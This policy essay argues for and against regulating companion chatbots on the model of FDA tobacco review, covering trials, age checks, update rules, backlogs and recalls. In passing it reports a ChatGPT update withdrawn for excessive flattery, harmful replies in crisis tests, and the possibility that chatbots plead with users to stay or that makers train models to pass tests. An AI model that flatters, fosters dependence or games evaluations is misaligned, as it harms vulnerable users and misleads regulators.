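Many questions can be answered without reading the conversations, though. The time, length and number of sessions can show heavy use, late-night use and sudden increases. People also seem more willing to share this data than their conversations. In the follow-up to Zhao and colleagues' trial, 326 of 442 participants (74%) shared their ChatGPT usage figures, whereas in the survey of Character.AI users described earlier, only 237 of 1,131 (21%) shared their chat histories. The studies recruited different people, so the comparison is rough.

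When a study needs the content of conversations, researchers could submit their analysis to a secure system that returns only totals for large groups. A few vetted clinicians could check the company's labels by reading a random sample of conversations on computers that don't allow copying. University researchers should be able to apply for this access, because a regulator's staff may not think of every question or have time to pursue it.

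Linking chatbot use to health records is more intrusive, and it is difficult because Americans have no single national health record and many chatbot accounts don't carry a real name. The maker could ask for consent when people join a staged release. An independent organization would then match coded identities without showing diagnoses to the company or chats to the hospital. People in crisis may be less likely to agree, which would make the product look safer than it is. A study in a country with national health registers, such as Denmark, could partly check for this, because researchers there could count hospital visits for the whole group of people who refused.

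### When the maker runs its own studies

Tobacco companies damaged the reputation of industry-funded science. In 1954 American cigarette makers founded a research committee and promised the public that they would investigate the health effects of smoking. They used the committee for decades to cast doubt on the evidence, and in 2006 a federal judge found that they had deceived the public about the dangers. The bias also appeared in the scientific literature. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on passive smoking and found that authors with ties to the tobacco industry had written 29 of the 39 that concluded it was not harmful.

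A chatbot maker could get a favorable result without falsifying anything. It could choose a comparator and an outcome that favor its product, such as journaling and mood in the Canadian student trial. It could also exclude people with a history of depression, or end the study before the appeal of a warm chatbot fades.

An applicant could also run many trials and submit only the best one. If a chatbot has no effect, each trial has a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant benefit. With ten trials, the chance that at least one does is 22%. A single trial that measures 20 unrelated outcomes has a 40% chance of showing at least one false benefit.

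Studies that involve the company can still produce unflattering results. OpenAI's study with MIT, for example, linked heavy chatbot use to loneliness. But OpenAI could choose whether to run and publish that study. A company whose product's authorization depended on the results would be under more pressure to get favorable ones.

The FDA's rule already requires a tobacco company to submit each study's protocol with every amendment, the plan for analyzing the results, the reasons for the sample size, and the data on each participant. FDA reviewers can use the plan and the data to redo the analysis. The company must also disclose researchers' financial conflicts of interest as far as it can. A company official must certify that the application is true and complete, and a false statement can be a crime.

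These safeguards work only for studies the regulator knows about. A chatbot law could therefore require makers to register every trial publicly before it starts, stating its main outcome, comparator and length, and to report the results whatever they are. The regulator could then check the application against the register and ask what happened to any trials it left out.

Registration also lets readers check whether researchers changed their planned analysis, instead of taking the choice of method on trust. Zhao and colleagues had registered a comparison of scores at the start and end of their trial, but their main analysis also used all the surveys in between. They disclosed the change and reported that the original approach gave similar estimates.

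The regulator should also require an independent replication of the one or two trials that decide an application. The regulator would choose the researchers and the maker would pay through a fee, so that the researchers didn't depend on the maker for their next contract. If the first result was a fluke, a second trial would have only a 2.5% chance of repeating it.

The cost is modest for a large company. Zhao and colleagues paid each person up to about $102 in the 14-day group and $28 in the one-day group. At those rates, paying 1,570 people per group would cost about $200,000, plus staff and software. This could still be too much for a small developer, so a regulator might waive the replication for products with few users.

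Behavior tests are even easier to assign to someone other than the maker. Stanford HAI and its co-signers suggest a trusted outside evaluator, modeled on the US government laboratory that tests facial recognition software. Companies submit their software, and the laboratory runs the same tests on all of it. For chatbots, the evaluator would need to keep some scenarios secret, or makers could train their models to pass them.

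Studies of rare harms are the hardest to replicate, because there may never be another 470,000 new users to enroll. In that case, two independent teams could analyze the same records without seeing each other's work. They would catch errors in the analysis and choices that favor a particular result, but not problems in the records, such as a company's failure to log certain conversations. The regulator would have to inspect the company's systems to find those problems.

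## Age checks as a substitute for proof of benefit

A maker whose trials show little benefit can also improve its product's net effect by keeping it away from the people it would harm. On May 5, 2026, the FDA accepted this argument when it authorized flavored pods for the Glas G2, an e-cigarette that stays locked until an adult proves their age.

### The Glas decision

Two of the four pods are menthol. The other two, sold as Gold and Sapphire, taste of mango and blueberry. They are the first e-cigarettes the FDA has authorized in a flavor other than tobacco or menthol. According to the FDA (2026), the buyer unlocks the device by verifying their age and identity with a government ID and pairing the device with a phone. The phone app then runs biometric checks at random times to confirm that the same person is still using the device.

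FDA's *Director's Summary of Glas G2 Electronic Cigarette Products* (2026), the memo explaining the decision, adds that the phone must stay within about 10 meters. The device locks after an hour out of contact. It also rejects counterfeit pods, and users can't refill the real ones.

Glas had run a three-month randomized trial in which adults who smoked more than 10 cigarettes a day and had no plans to quit used one of the pod flavors. Depending on the flavor, 12% to 18% switched completely, and nearly half of all participants cut their smoking by at least 50%. But no other flavor did significantly better than tobacco flavor, so the pods would have failed the added-benefit test.

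The FDA waived that test. It concluded that the lock reduced the risk to young people enough that the flavored pods "did not need to demonstrate an added adult benefit".

### How a lock changes the sum

The reasoning follows from the net-effect formula. If a mango pod got 1,000 more smokers to switch than a tobacco pod does in the invented country with 1,000,000 smokers and 4,000,000 young non-users, those smokers would gain 5 healthy years each, or 5,000 in total. Without a lock, 40,000 young people would start vaping and lose half a year each, or 20,000 years in total, so the pod would fail the net-effect test badly. A perfect lock would prevent that loss, and the small adult benefit would be enough for the pod to pass.

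An imperfect lock could also be enough. In this example, the pod passes if fewer than 25% of those 40,000 young people get around the lock. If the setup also deters a tenth of the smokers who would have switched, the limit falls to 22.5%.

But the mango pod must still provide some benefit to adults. The FDA had authorized the Glas device and a tobacco-flavored pod in March, according to CSP Daily News' *FDA Authorizes First Non-Tobacco, Non-Menthol Vapes*. If the mango pod gets no more smokers to switch than the tobacco-flavored pod would alone, it adds no benefit, and even a few teenagers getting past the lock would make its net effect negative.

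Glas could answer that mango attracts smokers who would never buy a tobacco-flavored pod. Scientific American's *Anti-nicotine advocates and lawmakers criticize the FDA's decision to approve flavored vapes* quotes Glas's chief executive, Sean Greenbaum, as saying the company's data show that flavors can play "an important role" in moving smokers off cigarettes. That may be true, but comparing switching rates by flavor can't test it. A better trial would offer one group of smokers only the tobacco pod and another every flavor, then count how many in each stopped smoking.

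### A six-page memo and 43 test subjects

The FDA's memo on Glas is six pages long, compared with more than 90 for Juul's menthol pods, and the agency posted it more than a month after the decision. As ABC News' *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (2026) points out, the memo omits the number of smokers in the trial. That number matters because a trial needs about 550 people per flavor to reliably tell a switching rate of 12% from one of 18%. The trial could have missed a flavor's real advantage if Glas enrolled far fewer people, but the flavors probably add little if it enrolled more.

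Some of the memo's cancer figures also contradict one another. It lists the lifetime risk from the flavored pods as 286 to 2,000 cases per 100,000 users, or 1.4% to 10% of the risk from cigarettes. But it lists the cigarette risk as 10,000 cases, which would make the upper figure 20%. Either way, the riskiest pod carries a much lower cancer risk than cigarettes, but more than seven times the median risk of the e-cigarettes the FDA had already authorized. A smoker who switched to that pod instead of an authorized e-cigarette with the median risk would lose part of the benefit of switching.

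In a small test of the lock, none of 43 people under 21 activated the device, while 83% to 96% of 120 adults completed the process. By the rule used earlier for simulated chats, this result is compatible with the lock failing to stop up to about 7% of people under 21. In the invented example, the pod would still produce a gain at that failure rate, so the small sample alone isn't enough reason to reject it.

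More seriously, the test measured whether young people could activate a locked device, when many would get one that somebody else had unlocked. An older brother could verify his age and pass the vape around at a party with his phone in his pocket. He could also lend the vape out for most of an hour before it locked. The random biometric checks make this harder, but nobody has published how often they catch anyone. The FDA concedes that the test took place under controlled conditions and that some risk to young people may remain. Glas must measure how well its youth protections work and report the results.

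Two months earlier, the FDA had been more skeptical. In its draft guidance on the sliding scale, it said that a maker relying only on a device lock for a flavor that strongly appeals to young people had an "especially high burden" of proof, according to Tobacco Law Blog. *FDA's Authorization of Fruit-Flavored Glas E-Cigarettes Is Big Step Backward* (Richardson, 2026) quotes the same draft on "the current lack of real world experience" with such locks. That position is hard to reconcile with the FDA's later one, since a test on 43 people does little to meet a high burden of proof.

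Politics may help explain the change. ABC News reports that FDA scientists had approved several flavors in February, but a senior official blocked the decision. CSP Daily News cites a report that, days before the authorization, President Trump rebuked the FDA's commissioner for moving too slowly on flavored vapes. These reports are a reason to want a fuller public record, though they don't show that the authorization was wrong.

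The American Lung Association objects that the FDA should not test the locking technology by authorizing fruit flavors. The objection is reasonable, although the agency could hardly learn how a lock performs in homes without letting some people use it there. A limited release, like the staged release suggested earlier for chatbots, would have tested the lock with fewer teenagers at risk.

Lempert, Glantz and colleagues (2026), in *FDA's draft guidance on the considerations related to youth risk*, want the FDA to prohibit the technology. They warn that connecting a vape to a phone raises serious privacy issues and would let a company use data on how each person inhales to adjust the device remotely and make it more addictive. They offer no evidence that Glas does this. The Reason Foundation, in *The FDA's flavored e-cigarette guidance could keep adult smokers from safer alternatives*, worries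 instead that few smokers will adopt fruit-flavored products if the only legal ones have locks. If so, the locks would reduce the benefit to smokers as well as the harm to young people.

### Juul2's optional lock

On August 28, 2026, the FDA authorized Juul2, an updated Juul device, with one tobacco and one menthol pod. Users don't have to turn on its age verification or lock, as Clearing the Air's *FDA authorises JUUL2 as second vape with age-gating technology* (2026) notes, although some coverage presented the authorization as a second success for age-gating. An optional lock can help parents keep a child from using their vape, but it doesn't stop a teenager who buys their own and leaves the lock off.

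The FDA authorized Juul2's menthol pod by the older route, proof of benefit. After six weeks, 28.4% to 49.3% of menthol users had stopped smoking, compared with 19.9% to 34.6% of tobacco-flavor users, according to the FDA. The agency decided this benefit outweighed the risks, including the pod's possible appeal to young people. Outsiders can't easily judge the company's plans for limiting that appeal, because they are blacked out in the public copy of FDA's *Marketing Granted Orders* (2026).

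Juul intends to apply for more flavors, according to CBS News' *Juul can sell updated e-cigarette with age-verification system, FDA says* (2026), and it may not need a mandatory age lock for them. The FDA reportedly told Glas in an October letter that flavored vapes can be authorized without one if the maker has other evidence. This account comes from CaraComp's *Age Verification* (2026), a post by a face-recognition vendor that cites the trade site Vaping360. Glas had asked the FDA about this after a larger competitor began selling flavored pods for a device with no lock. A strict lock makes a product less convenient for adults, so a company has little reason to build one if rivals can sell similar flavors without it.

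### How chatbot companies check age

A chatbot maker could argue, as Glas did, that if minors can't use its product, the regulator should require less proof that it benefits adults. This argument depends first on how well age checks keep minors out. Companies use several methods to check age, often together.

| Method | How it works | How a minor can get through |
|---|---|---|
| Age prediction | Software guesses a user's age from account details and behavior | Using a parent's account, or simply behaving like an adult |
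| Face estimation | Software guesses age from a selfie or short video | Looking older, or showing the camera another face |
| ID check | The user submits a document, often with a selfie to match it | Getting an adult to complete the check |
| Operating system signal | The phone tells the app the user's age range, usually as set by a parent | Using a device that an adult set up for themselves |

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction for ChatGPT in January 2026. The software uses signals such as the account's age, the time of day the person uses it and the age they gave. Adults it misclassifies as teenagers get the teen version described earlier until they verify their age through an outside company.

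The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's software had at one point mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. The rate may have changed since then, and it doesn't include teenagers who deliberately mislead the system.

Character.AI went further and ended open-ended chat for users under 18 in November 2025, after first limiting them to two hours a day. They could still use other features, such as making stories with the characters. The company combined its own age prediction with outside verification services.

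Face estimation is better measured than age prediction, because the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, runs standard tests of it. In its 2024 report, the best program's estimates on a large set of visa photographs were off by 3.1 years on average, which is not precise enough to tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. If the errors follow a bell curve, the program would estimate about 30% of 16-year-olds to be 18 or older.

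A company can deal with this by setting the cutoff higher. If it lets people in only when they appear to be at least 25, about 1% of 16-year-olds pass. But nearly 80% of 22-year-olds fail and have to show an ID instead, so keeping out more teenagers means collecting IDs from many young adults.

Evasion is much harder to measure than error. When Britain began requiring strict age checks for pornography and some other content in July 2025, Proton, which sells software that can disguise a user's location, reported that British sign-ups had risen by more than 1,400%. People also passed the face scan on Discord, a chat platform, by showing it a video game character. Many of these people were probably adults who didn't want to hand over an ID, so neither report gives an evasion rate for minors.

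A regulator could measure evasion directly by hiring teenagers to try to get past the age check. The testers should be free to use whatever they would use at home, including an older sibling's help, and should get a bonus if they succeed. The test could stop at the welcome screen, so no child would have to talk to the chatbot. If none of 300 testers got in, the regulator could rule out a success rate above about 1% for people like them.

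### What a 10% evasion rate means

Suppose 6 million minors in a country would use the adult version of a chatbot if there were no age check, and 10% of them evade the check. The number of exposed minors then falls to 600,000. If 20% evade it, the number is 1.2 million.

Harm may not fall by the same proportion, because the teenagers who most want to use the chatbot will try hardest to get around the check. Suppose 300,000 of the 6,000,000 would become heavy users, and half of them evade the check.

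| Group | Would use it without a check | Share who evade | Still exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 300,000 | 50% | 150,000 |
| Other minors | 5,700,000 | 7.9% | 450,000 |
| All minors | 6,000,000 | 10% | 600,000 |

The company could truthfully report that its age check keeps out 90% of minors. But if nearly all of the harm falls on heavy users, the check prevents only about half of it. A regulator should therefore ask which minors evade the check as well as how many.

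It should also ask where the other 5,400,000 go. With hundreds of companion apps available, some of them will move to a product with weaker checks and worse replies. Teenagers whom OpenAI identifies can still use a version of ChatGPT, which probably gives them less reason to lie about their age than a complete ban would. A teen version with a moderately accurate check could therefore protect more children than a strict ban on one app.

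### Adults, privacy and teenagers who lose help

Age is a reasonable basis for deciding who should avoid flavored vapes, but it poorly predicts who is at risk from a chatbot. Sophie Rottenberg was 29, and some of the worst chats in the Singapore crisis tests involved a simulated elderly widow.

Suppose that minors make up a tenth of the invented chatbot's ten million users and receive a tenth of the benefit, but suffer a fifth of the deaths and a fifth of the dependence. A perfect age check would raise the net effect from +1,000 healthy years to +1,800, but 80 of the 100 deaths would remain. The FDA could waive part of the proof for Glas because the lock was supposed to remove the main harm. For a chatbot, the regulator would still have to ask whether the benefits to adults outweighed the harms, and the evidence on that is weak.

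If a company restricted users based on signs of distress instead of age, it could limit access for people in crisis who have nobody else to talk to, and they might learn to hide their feelings to avoid the restrictions. Safer replies would protect them without requiring the company to identify them first.

Age checks can also harm people who were never at risk. In 2025, Discord disclosed that hackers who attacked an outside contractor may have obtained government ID photos from about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to dispute a decision about their age. A similar leak from a chatbot company could be worse if it connected people's legal names to conversations about their marriages or illnesses. An operating system signal reduces this risk because the app receives only an age range. A separate company could also check the document, report that the person is an adult and delete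 the file.

Some adults will be shut out even when nothing leaks. In the Glas test, between 4% and 17% of adults didn't get through the check. A chatbot check may be easier because it doesn't need a paired device, but people without an ID or a recent phone would still have trouble. Some of them are poor or elderly and may have the fewest other sources of help.

Age checks can also deprive teenagers of help. A 15-year-old who is afraid to tell their parents that they are gay, or who is being abused at home, may find it easier to ask a chatbot what to do. A good reply could lead them to a helpline or a trusted teacher. Requiring a parent's permission would be least useful to teenagers who can't safely turn to their parents. None of the trials described earlier included children, so nobody knows how common this kind of help is or how it compares with the harm.

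Losing access suddenly could also hurt teenagers who are already attached to a character, as Replika users' reactions to the removal of erotic role-play suggest. Character.AI's two-hour limit gave its young users a few weeks to adjust. A regulator that ordered a similar change could require a longer transition, with a way to save old conversations and a referral to human support. It could also ask the company to track how the teenagers who lost access were doing some months later.

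## Model updates, products already on sale, and withdrawal

Results from trials, crisis tests and age checks apply to one version of a chatbot, which its maker may replace within weeks. Tobacco authorization avoids this problem by covering a fixed product. Under the 2009 Act, "any modification" makes a tobacco product new, and the FDA interprets this strictly. Helix Innovations' *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over slow reviews, cites FDA guidance that counts even changes too small to measure in the finished product as modifications, such as a different antimicrobial agent in the paper around a cigarette filter.

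The maker of an authorized e-cigarette can get a quicker review of some changes by filing a supplement to its original application, and the FDA has announced a pilot program for changes such as improved electronics. But the maker still needs permission before it sells the changed product.

A chatbot maker can switch to a new model, turn on memory, or edit the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) without needing permission. Even a modest update can matter. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it had made the chatbot too flattering. A companion app that runs on another company's model can also change without its developer choosing to, when that company retires the model.

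### What should count as a new version?

If the tobacco rule applied to chatbots, the regulator would have to review every change to them. If each of the 337 companion apps active in July 2025 changed its system prompt once a month, the regulator would receive about 4,000 applications a year. By mid-July 2026, the FDA had authorized 45 e-cigarettes and 26 nicotine pouches in total, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). The rule would also delay improvements. For example, OpenAI's October 2025 model handled difficult conversations about suicide better than the previous version, but users would have had to keep the older one until the regulator finished its review.

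The law could instead list the changes that need review, such as a new underlying model, persistent memory, a romantic persona or a version for minors. A list would be easier for companies to apply than a phrase like California's "substantially modified". But any list would include some harmless changes and miss some harmful ones. This one would probably have missed OpenAI's flattering update, because that update adjusted an existing model. Companies could also design around the list, much as disposable e-cigarettes spread when the FDA targeted only flavored pods and cartridges.

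Under a rule based on measured behavior, the company would run the same tests on the old and new versions and apply for review if the results got worse by more than a set amount, regardless of how it had changed the chatbot. By the formula used earlier for rare events, distinguishing a harmful-reply rate of 2% from one of 1% takes about 2,400 simulated chats with each version, which is affordable.

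The company should compare each update with the version that the regulator authorized. If it compared each update only with the previous one, and the law allowed a rise of half a percentage point each time, ten updates could raise the rate from 1% to 6% without triggering a review. The tests would also have to cover more than crises, since a chatbot could start pleading with users to stay without its crisis score changing.

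The FDA can already approve planned changes to medical software in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, which Congress added to the law in 2022, a device maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what results it will accept. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. This could work for routine chatbot updates, but a company can't say much about a model it hasn't trained yet.

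A combination of these rules seems best. New models and new relationship features would need review, while other updates would need it only if test results got worse. A company could release an urgent safety fix immediately and report it afterward. When many apps share a model, the regulator could review the new model once and have each developer rerun the behavior tests.

### How e-cigarettes came under review

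Any chatbot law would arrive after the market had formed, as the rules for e-cigarettes did. The 2009 Act at first covered only cigarettes, loose cigarette tobacco and smokeless tobacco. The FDA extended it to e-cigarettes in 2016, after they had been on sale for years. The agency gave makers two years to apply for authorization and let their products stay on sale during that time and for another year during the review.

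In 2017 the FDA moved the application deadline to 2022 and let products stay on sale until it reached a decision, however long that took. Health groups sued, and in 2019 a federal court in Maryland ruled that the agency had exceeded its authority. The court eventually set a deadline of September 9, 2020, and allowed products to stay on sale for up to a year after that.

Youth vaping surged while these products were on sale without orders, and Tobacco-Free Kids partly blames the 2017 policy. That policy probably explains less of the surge than the original decision to leave the products on sale. Even under the earlier timetable, makers that applied on time could have kept selling until about November 2019, by which time the surge had peaked. But the 2017 policy's later deadline removed the pressure to produce evidence.

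By the 2020 deadline, makers had applied to sell about 4.8 million products. The number is so large because each combination of flavor, nicotine strength and package size counts separately. A small company with 100 flavors, five strengths and four bottle sizes has 2,000 products. More applications followed, and Helix Innovations uses FDA data to show what had happened to about 25.4 million of them by October 2021:

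| Result | Applications |
|---|---|
| Refused before scientific review | 6.4 million |
| Authorized or denied | 1.2 million |
| Still pending | About 17 million |

The FDA authorized three new products in those two years. By March 2026 it had reduced the backlog to about 130,900 applications, mostly by turning applicants down. The complaint refers to a backlog of "millions", but the smaller figure comes from the agency's own data.

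In its August ruling on 1.2 million flavored products, the Fifth Circuit found that the FDA's repeated denials amounted to a rule, which the agency should have opened to public comment, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Tells FDA To 'Rethink' Rule Behind E-Cig Rejection*. If the FDA has to decide the applications for all of those products again, the backlog could grow again, to about ten times its size in March.

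### Missed deadlines and the illegal market

The 2009 Act requires the FDA to decide on an application within 180 days of receiving it. The tobacco company Altria owns Helix, which makes nicotine pouches, and NJOY, which makes e-cigarettes. Helix and NJOY say the FDA has missed the deadline for all of their applications, and that some have been pending for more than six years.

The two sides disagree about when the 180 days begin. Under its 2021 rule, the FDA starts counting when it has all the information it needs, which can include product samples that a company may not send until the agency asks. Helix says it once waited 179 days to learn that the FDA would not accept a set of applications because one form was out of date. Helix resubmitted them, and in December 2025 the FDA authorized six of the pouches. The FDA called this a record three months, counting from the start of its scientific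 review, but 361 days had passed since Helix resubmitted the applications.

Helix and NJOY sued in Texas on September 2, 2026. They want the court to strike down the 2021 rule and stop the FDA from enforcing premarket review against their products once an application is more than 180 days old. Subsidiaries of R.J. Reynolds, another large tobacco company, then asked to join the case, according to Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule*. The appeals court for Texas upheld the FDA's rule in February (Reisman, 2026, *5th Circ. Affirms FDA's Vape Rule Despite Small Biz Concerns*), which is an obstacle for the companies. That challenge concerned small businesses, so the argument about the deadline may still be open.

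If the companies could sell their products whenever the FDA was late, the burden of proof would effectively move from the maker to the agency, and a maker would benefit from filing an application too long to review in 180 days. Reynolds and Helix had already cited the FDA's lateness in 2025, when they moved to sell products without orders, according to Vaping360's *Big Tobacco Is Fed Up With the FDA*. The FDA told Reynolds that selling its product would be illegal. Tobacco-Free Kids argues that a product without an order is illegal no matter how late the decision is.

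The companies have a real grievance because many of their competitors never applied. NACS, a trade association for convenience stores, quotes a Reuters report describing a "booming illegal market" within a $22 billion American market. Helix blames slow reviews for the spread of unauthorized products, many of them from China. Faster reviews would give shops more legal products, but they wouldn't stop importers who ignore the law. The FDA also knows little about the foreign manufacturers because only domestic ones have to register. In June, the FDA proposed a rule to help it identify illegal foreign products.

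Illegal chatbots would be harder to stop than illegal vapes, which customs officers can at least seize at the border. Bernstein suggests making app stores remove companion apps that break the rules and cutting off payments to those apps. This would probably stop many casual users, but it would not stop people who use a foreign website or run a freely available model on their own computer.

A chatbot law should also state what happens when the regulator misses a deadline. If companies release a major model every few months, a 180-day review could end just as the model's replacement is ready. Approving late applications automatically would remove the burden of proof, and delaying them indefinitely would favor companies that never applied. Charging applicants fees to pay for enough reviewers would make missed deadlines less likely.

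### Selling a product before the decision

On May 8, 2026, the FDA announced that it would generally not prioritize enforcement against certain e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches sold without authorization. The FDA's *Enforcement Priorities for Certain New Tobacco Products Marketed Without Premarket Authorization* (2026) explains that the agency "lacks the resources to pursue enforcement against every product". To qualify, a product generally needs a pending application that has passed two initial checks for completeness. If the product is an e-cigarette in a flavor other than tobacco, the application must also contain the data needed to judge its effect on public health.

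The FDA can still act against a qualifying product if, for example, it resembles a toy or contains an unusually large amount of nicotine. The agency also planned to publish a list of qualifying products. It warned that being listed would not make authorization more likely, but a shopkeeper could easily take the list as permission to sell.

FDA officials had recently argued against such a policy. In 2023 the agency refused a similar request from a vaping trade group, partly because allowing these sales was "outside of its statutory authority". In March 2026 the acting director of its tobacco center, Bret Koplow, worried that a public list could encourage sales of products that had not undergone any scientific review.

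Tobacco-Free Kids, the American Academy of Pediatrics and other plaintiffs sued on July 14 in the same Maryland court that had rejected the 2017 policy. They argue that the FDA has replaced review before sale with review after sale, and that only Congress can make that change. The 2026 policy is narrower than the 2017 one because it requires a fairly complete application. But a complete application can still describe a product that does more harm than good, and the FDA will not know until it has weighed the evidence.

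Removing a product also gets harder once a company depends on selling it. Law360's *Vape Co. Eyes Intervention In FDA E-Cigarette Suit* reports that about five months after the policy began, the maker of Naked 100, a brand of flavored vaping liquid, asked to defend it in court because reversing it could push the company's products off shelves.

In 2022, Congress took a stricter approach to makers that avoided FDA review by using nicotine that did not come from tobacco. It brought their products under the law and gave them 30 days to apply. Products with applications could stay on sale for another 60 days, after which they became illegal unless the FDA had authorized them. The deadline prevented indefinite legal sales without authorization, but the FDA could hardly have reviewed many products in that time.

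A law for chatbots could use a longer timetable and require applications in stages, starting with the products that the most minors use for long periods. While waiting for a decision, a company would have to meet basic safety limits and could not add relationship features. Its temporary permission would end on a fixed date, though the regulator could extend it once if the delay was the regulator's fault.

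Exempting every chatbot already on sale would copy one of the worst features of the tobacco law, though it would be simpler. Cigarettes sold in February 2007 can stay on the market without a public health review, while much less toxic products have to pass one. Reason's *The FDA promises to streamline the dauntingly complex rules* (2026) complains that makers of vapes and pouches face burdensome requirements that do not apply to cigarettes. Exempting old chatbots would likewise give companies a reason to keep selling an old model instead of submitting a safer one for review.

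### Monitoring and the power to withdraw

The maker of an authorized tobacco product must keep records and send the FDA regular reports. It must report any serious and unexpected health problem within 15 days of learning of it. The FDA must withdraw a product's marketing order, after offering the maker a hearing, if it finds that continued sale is no longer appropriate for the protection of public health. It can also withdraw an order because of false statements in the application or repeated failures to report. If a product is likely to cause serious harm beyond what tobacco products ordinarily cause, the FDA can suspend its sale more quickly.

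The chatbot equivalent of a health report would be an incident report covering, for example, a suicide attempt, a psychotic episode or a failed alert to a parent. It should include the chatbot's version and the relevant messages, so investigators could test whether other users would get the same reply. Bernstein also asks whether organizations that provide chatbots should have to report. A school, for instance, might notice that students had grown attached to an AI tutor when the tutor's maker could not.

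Incident counts are hard to interpret on their own. They rise with the number of users and after news coverage, and they vary by chance. If a product averages five reports a month, it will have 12 or more in about one month out of 180. A regulator watching 300 such products would see one or two false alarms every month, so a jump in reports should prompt an investigation but not automatic withdrawal.

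Data on how people use chatbots would help the regulator interpret the reports. Bernstein wants companies to disclose changes in use, such as in the hours people spend with a companion chatbot. Companies already collect much of this information for advertising and training, so reporting it should add little work. A sharp rise in heavy use among minors could give the regulator a warning before anyone was seriously hurt.

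A chatbot authorization could set its triggers in advance, which the FDA did not do for Zyn:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| An update pushes harmful replies above the cap | Return to the last authorized version |
| Heavy use by minors doubles | Turn off daily rewards and similar features for minors during an investigation |
| Several serious incidents involve similar replies | Stop new sign-ups and correct the replies |
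| New studies show a net loss of health | Hold a hearing, then begin withdrawal |

The first response depends on the company keeping the older version in working order and on that version still being safer, which it may not be if the update fixed a different danger.

### Bernstein's case for recalls

In the May 2026 Brookings policy brief cited earlier, Bernstein proposes approval before sale as the baseline for new AI companions. A company would have to show that its product:

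- operates within guardrails, such as those against encouraging suicide or sexually exploiting minors;
- does not foster excessive use;
- does not displace human relationships.

Because so many companions are already available, Bernstein considers recall the most urgent tool. Companies recall most defective cars and medical devices voluntarily, partly because a regulator could force them to. Software is also easier to recall than a physical product. Carmakers now fix some defects with remote updates, and a chatbot company could likewise turn off a harmful feature for everyone without asking users to do anything.

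Bernstein argues that approval alone would not be enough, because AI systems learn from new data and companies' incentives change. The first reason is somewhat overstated, since most chatbots do not retrain themselves during conversations and change mainly because companies update them. But the second reason is strong, because a company that starts selling advertisements has more reason to keep people talking.

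Bernstein also describes proposed bans on companion chatbots for minors as recalls, because a company could bring back its product after making it safe. The comparison is only partly right. Regulators usually recall a particular product after finding a defect in it, while these bills would exclude a whole type of product. A redesigned companion could return only if it fell outside the ban or if the law created a way to prove it was safe.

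The proposal follows drug and device law rather than the tobacco test. At a panel on the brief, recorded in Brookings' *AI Companion Bots as a Public Health Issue* (2026), Bernstein compared the effect of loneliness to smoking 15 cigarettes a day. But all three proposed requirements concern harm, and none addresses how many people a companion would help or what its users would otherwise be doing.

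A companion chatbot that helped many people recover from depression could pass the tobacco test even if it slightly reduced the time some of them spent with friends. It might fail Bernstein's third requirement. Bernstein counts ChatGPT among the products with companion features, and it might fail too, since Zhao and colleagues found that people saw others more when they gave up AI for two weeks. A regulator would need to decide how much human contact a product may displace. Bernstein's requirements would still be easier to apply than a full population estimate, because nobody would have to convert friendship into healthy years.

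### When attached users lose a chatbot

A recall can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. Bernstein notes that adults in intimate relationships with AI companions have been very distressed when a new version changed their companion's personality. Bernstein cites a forum for Replika users, and the people who post there may be unusually attached to their companions. At the Brookings panel, the health law scholar Sara Gerke compared losing access to a chatbot to losing access to drugs or alcohol, but still supported removing unsafe features for minors.

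A user who loses a chatbot companion may not be able to find the same one elsewhere, whereas a smoker whose brand disappears can buy a similar one. Users' distress can also discourage companies from making changes. When OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days.

A regulator could include this distress in its estimate. Suppose the invented chatbot with ten million users causes 200 deaths a year instead of 100, resulting in a net loss of 4,000 healthy years annually. Suppose also that sudden withdrawal lowers the quality of life of its 200,000 dependent users by 5% for about ten weeks. Each would lose roughly 0.01 healthy years, for a total of 2,000. Withdrawal would make up for that loss in six months, provided users didn't move to something equally harmful.

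People would lose another 1,000 healthy years during a three-month phase-out because the chatbot would still be in use. The phase-out would be worthwhile only if it prevented more than half of the distress. The company could reduce the loss by refusing new users and correcting the most dangerous replies on the first day. But if investigators found that the chatbot was encouraging suicide and the company could not fix it quickly, the regulator should shut it down at once and arrange human support for its users.

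A company should plan for a shutdown before its chatbot goes on sale. Its application could include a shutdown plan with a notice period, a way for users to save their conversations, and referrals to people who can help. The company should set aside money for the plan, because it may have none left by the time it has to close the chatbot.

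## Legal authority for a chatbot standard, and the case against it

A regulator can require trials, age checks and shutdown plans only if a statute gives it that power. For chatbots, the closest such power in American law is the FDA's authority over medical devices, which can include software.

### What the FDA can reach now

Software counts as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent a disease. Intent depends largely on what the maker claims, so the same model can need FDA review under one label but not under another. Congress has also excluded some software functions from the definition, as Nixon Peabody's *For 2026, FDA signals shifts in digital health framework* (2026) explains. The FDA is also lenient with low-risk "general wellness" products, which under its January 2026 guidance can include those that claim to promote relaxation or manage stress, according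 to Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026). A companion app can therefore probably avoid review if it promises to help people unwind, but not if it promises to treat depression.

The agency has shown little interest in reaching further. In January, Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said of products like ChatGPT and Google that "we're not going to outrun that lion", as quoted by Pharmaceutical Executive (2026). Makary didn't want to shut such a product down over one inaccurate result, but did want to guard against major safety concerns. By contrast, Quincy Martin, a student fellow at Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, argues that the FDA should act against ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for health questions, as an unregulated device because its intended use includes diagnosis from symptoms. That reading of the law is plausible for a product with "Health" in its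 name, but it wouldn't cover a romantic companion that never mentions illness.

If the FDA tried to treat every companion chatbot as a device, it would risk repeating its failed 1996 attempt to regulate cigarettes. Under the major questions doctrine, courts now require "clear congressional authorization" when an agency claims an extraordinary power. The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Texas, summarizes the doctrine in an e-cigarette ruling, *VDX Distro v. United States Food & Drug Administration* (2026).

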